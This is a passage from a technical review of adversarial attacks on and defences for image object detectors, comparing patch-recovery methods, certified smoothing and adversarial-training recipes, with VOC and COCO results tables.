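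These results come from standard TOG attacks, which have no term for keeping the codeword consistent. An attacker who knew about the defence could add one. Görnhardt and colleagues point out that every decoding operation is differentiable, so they can use the inconsistency in training. An attacker could likewise compute a gradient that reduces the inconsistency. The 94% figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

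### Recovering objects that a patch hides

Flagging an image doesn't recover the missing stop sign. Finding and removing the patch can, but only if the patch looks as expected. Wu and colleagues tested SAC, a defence that looks for patch-shaped regions and fills them in. It cut the success rate of a square patch on people from 58.7% to 12.4%, but had no effect on any of four stop-sign attacks.

Their own defence, AdROD, makes no assumption about what a patch looks like. For each frame it creates ten versions of a small YOLO by adding random changes to the weights of some layers:

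$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

A generator network turns random numbers into two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, which are used to update a layer's original weight matrix $\Theta$. Generating these instead of a full-sized update reduces the generator from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. Each version of the detector also receives the image with the pixels shuffled inside every 4 by 4 block, in an order set by the same random numbers. The generator is trained only on clean images, and this training adapts each version to its own shuffling. A patch designed for the original YOLO then has to fool ten detectors it wasn't designed for, each of which receives it scrambled differently.

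In a test on stop signs in COCO images, varying both the weights and the shuffling reduced the patch's success more than varying either alone. The patch succeeded 61.3% of the time against versions that differed only in weights, 49.8% against those that differed only in shuffling, and 19.5% against those that differed in both.

AdROD accepts confident detections and a few uncertain ones on which the ten versions disagree most, then merges them with the original detector's output. It includes the uncertain ones because a patch rarely suppresses all ten versions equally, so they tend to disagree most about attacked objects. Accepting every object that any version reports would add many false detections. AP50 on clean COCO images falls only from 56.2 to 54.1.

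AdROD lowered the average success rate of Wu and colleagues' printed patch to 2.5% on the private road where they tested it. In the third-party vehicle test, it lowered the two patches' success rates from over 70% to 31.0% and 21.9%. Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one, which reduced the speed on an in-car computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4.

A second mode, AdROD-II, runs only the original detector until an object it has been tracking disappears abruptly for three frames. It then runs the other versions one at a time until one of them finds the object. This mode averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack, and attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on the private road. In simulated approaches to a stop sign, the full version missed no stops, while AdROD-II missed none at speeds up to 35 km/h but a few at 40 km/h, where the car had less time to start tracking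 the sign.

Wu and colleagues also attacked AdROD with patches designed with knowledge of the whole system except the random numbers drawn for each frame. The highest success rate was 25.7%, up from 19.5% for a patch designed without that knowledge. The worst case could be higher. The most successful patch was optimized against only two generated detectors at a time, and using ten made the patches less effective, even against the undefended YOLO. Ten detectors should represent the defence better than two, so the optimization may have failed to find the strongest patch.

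AdROD is also limited to recovering real objects that a physical pattern has hidden. It doesn't address false objects or attackers who can edit every pixel.

### What median smoothing guarantees

Every result so far depends on the attacks researchers happened to try. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no perturbation within a given limit can change the output by more than a stated amount. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) introduced one for detectors in *Detection as Regression*. Their method, median smoothing, runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and reports the median of each output.

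Take the left edge of the box around a horse, and let $q_p(x)$ be the value below which it falls in a share $p$ of the noisy copies. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for every perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $r$,

$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;q_{0.5}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $r=\sigma$, the two outer terms are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 16% of the noisy copies put the edge left of pixel 96 and 84% put it left of pixel 105, no perturbation of that size can move the median outside the range from 96 to 105. As $r$ grows, the percentiles approach 0 and 100 and the range becomes too wide to be useful.

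The radius that a detector can certify therefore depends on how much noise it tolerates. Noise with $\sigma$ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64 grey levels, is already heavy. An L2 radius of 0.25, spread evenly over a 300 by 300 colour image, allows a change of only 0.12 grey levels per value. Changing every value by 8 grey levels gives an L2 norm of 16.3, which is 65 times $\sigma$ and too large for a useful guarantee.

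According to *LipSSD*, median smoothing covers both box coordinates and classes, but Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times per image. That would take about 30 seconds with Wu and colleagues' YOLO, which processes 66.9 frames per second.

*LipSSD* also describes two newer methods, which calculate bounds on the network's outputs instead of sampling them. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues verified single-object detectors by finding the lowest IoU that any allowed perturbation could cause. The same year, Nirala and Sarkar trained a modified YOLOv2 to find runways in 128 by 128 pixel crops and certified it against perturbations that change each pixel value by no more than a set amount. Neither method yet works for large detectors and datasets. LipSSD itself certifies nothing, because its box corrections have no Lipschitz bound and a proof would also have to cover NMS.

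### Whether the alternatives replace adversarial training

*LipSSD* provides the most direct comparison, reporting VOC results for SSD and SLipSSD with and without Zhang and Wang's adversarial training. The L2 perturbation budget was 1 in training and 5 in these tests.

| Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack | DAG | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
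| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

On VOC at this budget, SLipSSD's constraints can't replace adversarial training. SLipSSD and the adversarially trained SSD have almost the same clean score, but the adversarially trained model does far better under every attack. The stricter LipSSD might do better under attack, but its clean score is only 56.6.

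Combining the two methods works better than SLipSSD alone. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination is slightly worse under the classification and localization attacks, which were used in training. It is better under the attacks that training didn't include, by 1.6 points for vanishing and 15.3 for mislabelling. This supports using Lipschitz limits alongside adversarial training, especially when the developer can't predict the attack.

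FROD's results also support combining its method with adversarial training. Without adversarial training of the detector, FROD roughly matches older adversarial methods after ten PGD steps, but adding 20 epochs of adversarial training raised its score under the classification attack from 20.2 to 25.2.

The case for replacing adversarial training is stronger for physical patches. Wu and colleagues compared AdROD with a YOLO trained on stop signs carrying adversarial patches. On stop signs, the patch they used outdoors succeeded 19.5% of the time against AdROD and 19.0% against the adversarially trained YOLO. On people wearing a rectangular patch, the attack succeeded 17.2% of the time against AdROD and 67.6% against the YOLO. The two detectors' AP50 scores on clean images were nearly identical. Training on patched people and cars as well might have narrowed the difference, but the developer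 would have to anticipate which objects an attacker might choose. Adversarial training does have the advantage of not adding to the detector's running time.

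## How is a detector trained on adversarial images, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training leaves the detector's design alone and changes the images it learns from. Before each update, the training procedure attacks the current version of the detector, then trains it on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues had written this as a min-max problem for image classifiers, and Zhang and Wang extended it to detectors. Applied directly to a detector's two losses, the problem is

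$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y_k,b_k\})\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{loss}_{cls}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\{y_k,b_k\}\big)+\mathrm{loss}_{loc}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\{y_k,b_k\}\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, training adjusts $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss low. With $\epsilon=0$, the formula reduces to standard training.

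The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so training approximates it with an attack such as FGSM or PGD. The result depends on which attack the developer chooses, its budget and the loss it increases, and *LipSSD* notes that this dependence may limit protection against other attacks.

### One update in Zhang and Wang's method

Because the task gradients partly conflict, Zhang and Wang attack each loss separately and use the total loss to choose between the results. Their objective restricts the inner maximum to two sets of images:

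$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\bar x\,\in\,\mathcal S_{cls}\cup\mathcal S_{loc}}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(\bar x),\{y_k,b_k\}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the sum of the two losses. $\mathcal S_{cls}$ contains the images within the budget that maximize the classification loss, and $\mathcal S_{loc}$ those that maximize the localization loss. The method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), approximates this with single gradient steps:

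1. Draw a batch of 32 training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at that point. Change every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Return to the same random point and do the same with the localization loss.
4. Run the detector on both versions of each image and keep the version with the higher total loss.
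5. Update the detector's weights to lower the total loss on the images kept.

Suppose a pixel value is 128 in the photograph and the random start moves it to 123. If raising the value increases the classification loss, step 2 moves it from 123 to 131. If lowering the value increases the localization loss, step 3 moves it from 123 to 115, and clipping brings it back to 120. Suppose the image from step 2 has a classification loss of 6.0 and a localization loss of 1.5, while the image from step 3 has losses of 3.5 and 3.0. The detector trains on the image from step 2 because its total loss is higher, at 7.5 compared with 6.5. For another photograph in the same batch, it may train on the image from step 3. It never trains on the clean photographs.

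Both of MTD's sets lie inside the full set of allowed images, so its objective is easier to satisfy than the summed-loss objective. MTD could still train a better detector, because the most harmful images aren't necessarily the most useful for training.

### What the choice between tasks gains

Zhang and Wang compared MTD with three simpler versions on VOC. Two each attack one fixed loss, and the third attacks the summed loss, which is the direct application of adversarial training for classifiers. The scores are mAP at a budget of 8.

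| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localization loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |

Every version is far more robust than the standard detector. MTD beats summed-loss training in every column, by 9.3 points on clean images, 10.8 under the classification attack and 4.7 under the localization attack. Compared with the better of the two single-task versions, MTD scores 5.4 points higher under the classification attack, 1.3 higher under RAP and 0.5 higher under DAG, but 0.3 lower under the localization attack. Zhang and Wang give one score per detector and don't report how much scores vary across repeated training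 runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

In the single-task rows, unexpectedly, training on the localization loss gave the higher score under the classification attack, and training on the classification loss gave the higher score under the localization attack. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) lists two detectors with the same pair of clean scores as Zhang and Wang's table (46.7 and 51.9), but their scores under a ten-step classification attack are 23.6 and 14.6, the order one would expect. The 23.7 in Zhang and Wang's table may therefore overstate how much localization training protects the labels.

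### Photographs with many objects of one class

Chen, Kung and Chen noticed a different problem with attacking a detector's usual loss. SSD averages its loss over all the prior boxes matched to objects. If 40 of the matched boxes in a photograph belong to people and the other four to a dog, the dog has only 9% of the weight. The attack may then disrupt detection of the people but leave the dog correctly detected. A detector trained on such images learns little about finding dogs under attack.

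Their remedy is to compute the perturbation from a class-wise loss:

$$\mathcal L'_C=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\Big[\min\big(l^{\,ij}_{cls},\beta\big)+\min\big(l^{\,ij}_{loc},\beta\big)\Big]$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes in the image, $n_i$ is the number of matched boxes for class $i$, and $l^{\,ij}_{cls}$ and $l^{\,ij}_{loc}$ are the classification and localization losses for the $j$-th of those boxes. The people and the dog now each get half the weight, so one of the dog's boxes counts ten times as much as one of the people's.

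The limit $\beta$, which Chen, Kung and Chen set to 6, stops a single box from dominating the attack's objective. A classification loss of 6 means the detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.25%. Once a box's loss passes the limit, raising it further adds nothing to the objective, so the gradient comes only from boxes still below the limit.

They also trained an object-wise version, which keeps the limit but sums over all the boxes without balancing the classes. The table compares both versions with their own faster version of MTD. The attacks take ten steps at a budget of 8.

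| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, classification attack | VOC, localization attack | COCO, clean | COCO, classification attack | COCO, localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| MTD, fast | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Class-wise | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

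On VOC, balancing the classes did not help, and the object-wise version scored slightly higher throughout. On COCO, the class-wise version scored 2.6 points higher on clean images and 4.2 points higher under the classification attack. Chen, Kung and Chen attribute this difference to most VOC photographs containing few classes. Their explanation is consistent with the formula, because when an image has only one class, the two losses differ by a constant factor. The sign step ignores that factor, so the perturbations are identical.

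Compared with MTD, class-wise training mainly improved the clean score on VOC and gained one or two points under attack on COCO. It didn't make the classes equally robust, since under a class-wise attack on VOC, the class-wise detector's average precision was 43.5 for cars but 3.3 for cows. Some of that difference may exist on clean images too. The weighting balances classes only within each photograph, so it can't help a class that appears in few photographs.

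The limit $\beta$ may also explain part of MTD's advantage over summed-loss training. When Chen, Kung and Chen attacked both losses together without a limit, the resulting detector scored 17.3 under the classification attack and 31.0 under the localization attack. Limiting each task's loss to 6 raised these scores to 21.8 and 33.4, close to the results for fast MTD, although the clean score was 43.0, compared with 46.6 for MTD. So training on the summed loss may suffer because one loss grows too large, and not only because the gradients conflict. The evidence is a little inconsistent, since raising the limit from 2 to 8 steadily lowered the clean score from 53.5 to 34.3, but removing it gave 46.9.

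### Training time

Standard training computes one set of gradients per update. MTD computes three, one for each of its two attacks and one for the weights, and also runs the detector on both attacked images to compare their losses. Chen, Kung and Chen count 23 gradient computations per update for a version with ten-step attacks: ten for each attack, two for the comparison and one for the weights. They attribute this version to Zhang and Wang, but Zhang and Wang's published algorithm takes one step per attack.

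"Free" adversarial training, a method from image classification, avoids most of this extra computation by reusing each batch several times in a row. Each pass updates both the weights and the perturbation, and the next pass starts from the updated perturbation. The attack therefore grows stronger without a separate inner loop. Using each batch four times and cutting the number of epochs to a quarter keeps the total number of updates the same. Chen, Kung and Chen's fast class-wise training ran 3.19 times faster than MTD on the same four graphics cards.

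Li and colleagues also use free training with four passes per batch. Their detectors were about as robust as those trained with full PGD training, which takes 20 times as long, so the computing time is manageable.

### The loss of clean accuracy

The larger drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, mAP on clean images fell by one-third on VOC, from 72.1 to 48.0, and from 39.8 to 27.8 on COCO. They acknowledge a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes a drop in accuracy as common to all such training schemes.

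In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin put the loss of accuracy on VOC at "nearly 30%". They get this figure by subtracting the 48.0 scored by Zhang and Wang's adversarially trained detector from the 77.5 scored by a different standard SSD. Zhang and Wang trained their detector from scratch and kept batch normalization in the base network, while Dong and colleagues removed it and started adversarial training from a detector already trained on clean images. So 5.4 of the 29.5 points are a difference between two standard detectors.

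Li and colleagues offer a more controlled comparison, because they trained standard and robust versions in the same framework. With MTD at a budget of 8, SSD's score on clean VOC images fell from 76.2 to 55.3, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 80.4 to 60.0. The choice of attack loss hardly affected these scores. Class-wise training gave 54.2 for SSD and 58.2 for Faster R-CNN, and the summed loss gave 54.8 and 58.5.

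The starting point mattered far more. MTD's clean scores rose to 58.3 for SSD and 70.0 for Faster R-CNN when the base network was adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained at one-tenth of the usual learning rate. This roughly halved the drop in Faster R-CNN's clean score, from 20.4 points to 10.4. When Li and colleagues used summed-loss training on Faster R-CNN with various starting points, optimizers and learning rates, clean scores ranged from 44.6 to 69.7. The set-up with the lowest clean score also had the lowest score under the classification attack (15.7), and the one with the highest clean score had the highest (32.2), which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness would produce. Much of the clean accuracy lost in early studies must have come from a poor training recipe.

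Some of the loss remains even with the better recipe. The table gives clean AP50 on COCO for detectors that Li and colleagues trained at a budget of 4.

| Detector | Standard | Robust, base network pre-trained on clean images | Robust, base network pre-trained on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 41.2 | 49.3 |
| FCOS | 60.9 | 35.6 | 46.6 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 |

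Even in the last column, each detector loses between 12.8 and 14.3 points, and the proportional loss is greatest for small objects. On COCO's stricter score, Faster R-CNN's clean result fell by 38% for small objects (24.3 to 15.0) and 23% for large ones (52.6 to 40.7). FCOS lost 38% for small objects and 25% for large ones, and DN-DETR lost 36% and 20%. Zhang and Wang also list photographs with small objects among their robust detector's typical failures. For a car, a small object is often a distant pedestrian or sign, so the greatest proportional losses affect the objects that are most valuable to detect early.

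### Small gaps and low clean scores

Adversarial training lowers the clean score, so it can shrink the robustness gap without improving the detector's performance under attack. Zhang and Wang's COCO results include a clear example, using the RAP attack with 20 steps and a budget of 8.

| Detector | Base network | Clean | Attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | VGG-16 | 39.8 | 2.8 | 37.0 |
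| Robust SSD | VGG-16 | 27.8 | 16.5 | 11.3 |
| Robust SSD | DarkNet-53 | 20.9 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Robust SSD | ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 1.6 |

The ResNet-50 version has the smallest gap, but it scores lower than the robust VGG-16 version both on clean images and under attack. Its gap is smaller almost entirely because its clean score is 9.8 points lower. The DarkNet-53 version scores 2.3 points higher than VGG-16 under attack but 6.9 points lower on clean images. Zhang and Wang give no standard scores for DarkNet-53 or ResNet-50 on COCO, so it is unclear how much accuracy those two lost through adversarial training and how much they would have lacked without it.

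Which detector is preferable depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of the images is under attack, a rough average score is

$$(1-q)\,M_{clean}+q\,M_{attacked}$$

where $M$ is mAP. The robust VGG-16 detector overtakes the standard one only when $q$ exceeds $12.0/(37.0-11.3)$, or 47%. On VOC, MTD's break-even point under the classification attack is also 47%. The DarkNet-53 version overtakes the robust VGG-16 one at 75%.

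Few systems would face attacks on nearly half their images, so the number of attacks is unlikely to justify a robust detector with these scores. The case for one has to depend on the harm that a successful attack would do. The calculation doesn't measure that harm, because it counts all errors equally, and an object that an attacker has chosen to hide may matter far more than the average missed object. The calculation is also approximate, since mAP ranks the boxes from all images together.

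### Whether clean and attacked images conflict

Dong and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy arises because learning from clean images conflicts with learning from attacked ones. To test this, they further trained an MTD-trained detector on one batch of images and measured how its loss changed on a different batch. Training on clean images lowered the loss on most other clean images but raised it on most attacked images. Training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and this second effect was larger.

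This is direct evidence of conflict, but it has one weakness. After adversarial training, a detector is already close to the best weights it can find for attacked images, so almost any further change might raise its loss on them. The rise in loss on clean images after training on attacked ones is stronger evidence, although the extra training might have damaged the detector generally. Measuring how training on one attacked batch affects the loss on another would show whether it had, but Dong and colleagues' three plotted conditions don't include that check.

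Their second test compares gradients. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients that clean and attacked images produce in a given layer. Dong and colleagues define the entanglement between them as

$$R=\frac{g_1^{\top}g_2}{|g_2|^2}$$

They expected a good robust detector to have nearly orthogonal gradients, which would make $R$ close to zero. In the adversarially trained SSD, $R$ was high in many layers and sometimes negative in the first few. They interpret both findings as interference.

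Only the negative values clearly support that. To first order, an update of size $\gamma$ along $-g_2$, computed on attacked images, changes the clean loss by $-\gamma\,g_1^{\top}g_2$. If $g_1=(3,1)$ and $g_2=(1,2)$, then $R=1$ and the clean loss falls by $5\gamma$. If $g_1=(1,-2)$ instead, then $R=-0.6$ and the clean loss rises by $3\gamma$. A high positive $R$ therefore means that similar updates lower the loss on both clean and attacked images, which is the opposite of conflict. The loss test is better evidence, and the gradients suggest that any conflict is concentrated in the early layers of the base network.

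Dong and colleagues also found that MTD's detector assigns low confidence to its detections. Among boxes with a confidence above 0.3, typical values were about 0.7 on clean images and 0.6 under attack. Average precision does not reflect this, but a system with a fixed confidence threshold would need to lower it for the robust detector to avoid discarding correct boxes.

If learning from clean images conflicts with learning from adversarial ones, using the same weights for both forces a compromise. Dong and colleagues' RobustDet therefore adjusts its filters according to whether the image appears to be attacked.

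### Adversarial images that raise clean accuracy

Training on adversarial images doesn't have to lower clean accuracy. Chen, Xie and colleagues used them to improve EfficientDet detectors on COCO. Their method, Det-AdvProp, uses MTD's rule of attacking each loss separately and keeping the more harmful image, but differs from MTD in three ways.

It uses a budget of about one grey level instead of 8. It also trains on every clean image alongside its attacked version $\hat x$, with the objective

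$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{det}(x)+L_{det}(\hat x)\big]$$

where $L_{det}$ is the detector's total loss. And it gives the attacked images their own batch normalization, because their features have different averages from those of clean images. After training, the detector keeps only the clean set of averages and runs at its normal speed.

The table compares training methods on two sizes of EfficientDet, using COCO's main score. The corrupted images come from COCO-C, which applies 15 natural distortions, such as noise, snow and motion blur, at five severity levels. Both adversarial methods use a perturbation budget of 1.

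| Training | D1, clean | D1, corrupted | D3, clean | D3, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2 | 24.4 | 46.8 | 28.8 |
| Standard, three times as long | 40.3 | 24.4 | 47.0 | 28.8 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 38.0 | 24.7 | 45.3 | 29.9 |
| Det-AdvProp | 40.5 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 30.8 |

Zhang and Wang's method lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 and 1.5 points even at this tiny budget. Det-AdvProp raised it by 0.3 and 0.8 points and also did better on corrupted images. It takes about three times as long as standard training, but the second row shows that longer training alone explains little of the improvement. The largest gain on corrupted images across the EfficientDet range was 2.7 points, for D4. Det-AdvProp helped more against random noise than against any other type of distortion.

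The gains in clean accuracy are small, and Chen, Xie and colleagues chose the attack type for each detector using clean scores on the same validation images they report. For D1 they chose an attack that aims for random wrong labels. With an attack that raises the loss, as MTD's does, D1 scored 40.1, slightly below standard training. Larger detectors benefited more and tolerated stronger attacks. Under the random-label attack, a budget of 2 left D0, the smallest model, just below its score from standard training, while D5 scored higher with a budget of 2 than with 1. This fits the idea that a small network lacks the capacity to learn both clean and adversarial images well.

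Det-AdvProp shows that training on adversarial images can improve detection in ordinary photographs and bad conditions, which is different from withstanding an attack. Chen, Xie and colleagues tested their detectors on natural distortions and photographs from another dataset, but report no scores under adversarial attack. They trained with perturbations of at most 1, so there is little reason to expect these detectors to withstand perturbations of 8.

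## Do the reported gains survive stronger and different attacks?

A robust detector's score under attack is an upper bound on its robustness, because a better attack might lower it. Most published scores also come from attacks that the detector's developers chose. Li and colleagues tested three robust training methods on VOC under the same attacks. RobustDet lost all its robustness. MTD and class-wise training kept theirs, but did no better than the simplest form of adversarial training.

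### How step size changes an attack

With a budget of 8 grey levels, Li and colleagues' 20-step attack changes a pixel value by 2 levels per step, while the attacks in earlier studies of robust detectors changed it by the full 8 per step.

An attack that takes large steps can jump back and forth over the most harmful pixel value. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is 5 above its original value. Starting from the clean image, a step of 8 raises the pixel to 8 above. The gradient there has the opposite sign, so the next step returns the pixel to its original value, and the attack keeps alternating between the two. Steps of 2 raise the pixel to 2, 4 and then 6 above the original, after which it alternates between 4 and 6, each 1 away from the peak.

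A first step of 8 moves almost every pixel value to the edge of the budget, while steps of 2 build up the perturbation gradually. Both attacks have the same budget, so the small steps need not leave the final image looking more distorted.

### Why small steps defeat RobustDet

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* describes RobustDet as an SSD that uses different filters for clean and attacked images. A small network, the discriminator, first examines the image and outputs $M$ probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$. The detector has $M$ versions of each filter and blends them:

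$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

Suppose a filter weight is 0.5 in one version and −0.3 in the other. If the discriminator's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the detector uses 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.42. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, it uses −0.22. Training pushes the discriminator to give similar probabilities to images of the same kind and very different ones to clean and attacked images.

RobustDet's reported scores were 75.4 mAP on clean VOC images, only 2.1 points below the standard SSD, and 41.5 under a 20-step classification attack. Li and colleagues then attacked the released model using its developers' code and changed only the step size. The model's score under the classification attack fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of their own standard SSD. Under the localization attack, it fell from 45.2 to 3.9.

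Li and colleagues found that the discriminator works only when perturbations are large, and that several small updates can easily get past it. This is probably because a first step of 8 makes the image look attacked, so RobustDet switches to its robust filters and the attack has to continue against those. After a first step of 2, the discriminator may still classify the image as clean and keep the filters for clean images. Those filters are probably about as fragile as a standard detector's, and Zhang and Wang's standard SSD lost most of its accuracy at a budget of 2. Later steps can then follow a gradient that also passes through the discriminator, so the attack can do more damage without triggering the switch.

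The RobustDet paper recognized that an attacker could target the discriminator, and said that choosing the wrong filters would be "a disaster for the model". Adding a training loss to make the discriminator more robust raised the score under the paper's classification attack from 37.3 to 41.5. The paper also varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 20 and ran DAG for 150 steps, but none of these tests exposed the weakness.

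### What happened to the other methods

Li and colleagues trained their own versions of MTD and class-wise training, plus one that simply attacks the summed detection loss. All started from detectors already trained on clean VOC images. The table gives AP50 under an attack with a budget of 8 and 20 small steps.

| Training | SSD, classification attack | SSD, localization attack | Faster R-CNN, classification attack | Faster R-CNN, localization attack |
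|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.3 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MTD | 19.6 | 38.1 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Class-wise | 21.0 | 38.5 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Summed loss | 20.7 | 37.7 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| RobustDet | 0.7 | 3.9 | – | – |

Adversarial training still raises SSD's score from 1.3 to about 20 under the classification attack, and from 5.3 to about 38 under the localization attack. But it hardly matters which loss is attacked during training. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, MTD beat summed-loss training by 10.8 points under the classification attack, whereas here it scores 1.1 points lower. The remaining differences are small enough to come from chance variation between training runs.

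Li and colleagues changed the training as well as the attack, so their results don't show that Zhang and Wang's original detector would fall from 29.1 to 19.6. Chen, Kung and Chen had already measured 22.1 for a faster version of MTD and 22.4 for class-wise training under a ten-step attack. The new scores are only slightly lower, so small steps probably reduce these detectors' scores by a few points at most. This would be expected if their robustness comes from a flatter loss around each image, because small steps would then have no obstacles to get around.

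The new scores are also upper bounds on robustness. Li and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on image classifiers, because it is slow on detectors and partly specific to classification. Random restarts or a loss designed to defeat a particular detector might lower the scores further.

### Starting from a robust base network

Li and colleagues got much larger gains by changing where training starts. Their recipe has three parts:

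1. Take a base network that someone has already trained on adversarial ImageNet images.
2. Build a detector on it and train the whole detector on adversarial detection images, using the AdamW algorithm to update the weights.
3. Set the base network's learning rate to a tenth of the rate for the rest of the detector.

The third part keeps training from overwriting the base network's robust features, while the initially untrained layers that predict classes and boxes still get large updates.

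Each row of their Faster R-CNN results on VOC adds one change to those in the rows above it, so readers can follow the improvement step by step.

| Set-up | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network from a standard VOC detector, trained with SGD | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarially pre-trained base network | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
| Base network's learning rate cut to a tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
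| AdamW instead of SGD | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The base network accounts for 10.0 of the 13.2 points gained under the classification attack. The order of the changes matters, because switching to AdamW helps slightly in the last row but removed most of the robust base network's advantage at the full learning rate. Even at a fifth of the full rate, AdamW scored only 63.4 on clean images and 28.5 under attack. Rates between a hundredth and a tenth of the full rate all gave at least 67.5 and 30.8, so the exact rate matters little in that range.

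Longer training can't replace the robust base network. Li and colleagues trained detectors with base networks pre-trained on clean images for up to ten times as long, but the detectors' robustness levelled off well below that of the new recipe. When the new recipe's training time was doubled, the clean score rose only from 69.7 to 70.1, and the score under the classification attack fell from 32.2 to 31.2.

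The recipe improved SSD less than Faster R-CNN. With class-wise training, SSD's score under the classification attack rose from 21.0 to 27.7. Li and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher input resolution, but the two detectors differ in many other ways.

Adversarial pre-training takes about three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training. Downloading a public adversarially pre-trained model avoids the extra training time but limits the choice of base network. For example, YOLO detectors use custom base networks, and *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports finding no adversarially trained versions of them.

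### A smaller loss of clean accuracy

The recipe also allows a better balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images, depending on how many times "free" adversarial training uses each batch. With two uses instead of the usual four, Faster R-CNN scored 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under the classification attack. Its clean score was only 4.7 points below the standard detector's, and it was more robust than any Faster R-CNN trained by the older methods. With six uses, it scored 64.7 on clean images and 31.1 under the attack, both lower than with four.

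The recipe also lowers the break-even point, the share of attacked images above which a robust detector has the better average score. For the summed-loss Faster R-CNN under the classification attack, it is 54% with the older starting point, 25% with the new recipe and 16% when each batch is used twice, which is still high for most systems.

### Results on COCO

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO at a budget of 4, using summed-loss training and ResNet-50 base networks. The table gives AP50 under attack.

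| Detector | Classification attack: standard | Clean pre-training | Adversarial pre-training | Localization attack: clean pre-training | Adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.1 | 18.6 | 25.5 | 33.7 | 40.5 |
| FCOS | 1.4 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 33.9 | 44.4 |
| DN-DETR | 0.2 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

The first column shows detectors trained only on clean images. The other columns show detectors adversarially trained on COCO, which differ in how their base network was pre-trained. The robust base network adds 6.9 to 9.3 points under the classification attack. It also helps with localization, except on DN-DETR, where the difference is only 0.2 points.

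On COCO's stricter score, the three robust detectors lose about 60% of their clean score for small objects under the classification attack, compared with about 45% for large ones. Their scores for small objects fall to between 5.3 and 6.4. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size depends on clean accuracy at that size. The ranking supports this, but the larger proportional loss shows that low clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the poor results on small objects.

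The three detectors have very different designs, yet their scores under the classification attack are within 2.5 points of one another. Changing the base network to ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size, makes a bigger difference, raising the scores to between 31.7 and 32.4. Part of that gain could come from ConvNeXt-T's design rather than its robustness, so it is more informative to compare two adversarially trained versions of the network. One classified 44.4% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack and the other 48.8%. Detectors built on the second version scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher under the classification attack.

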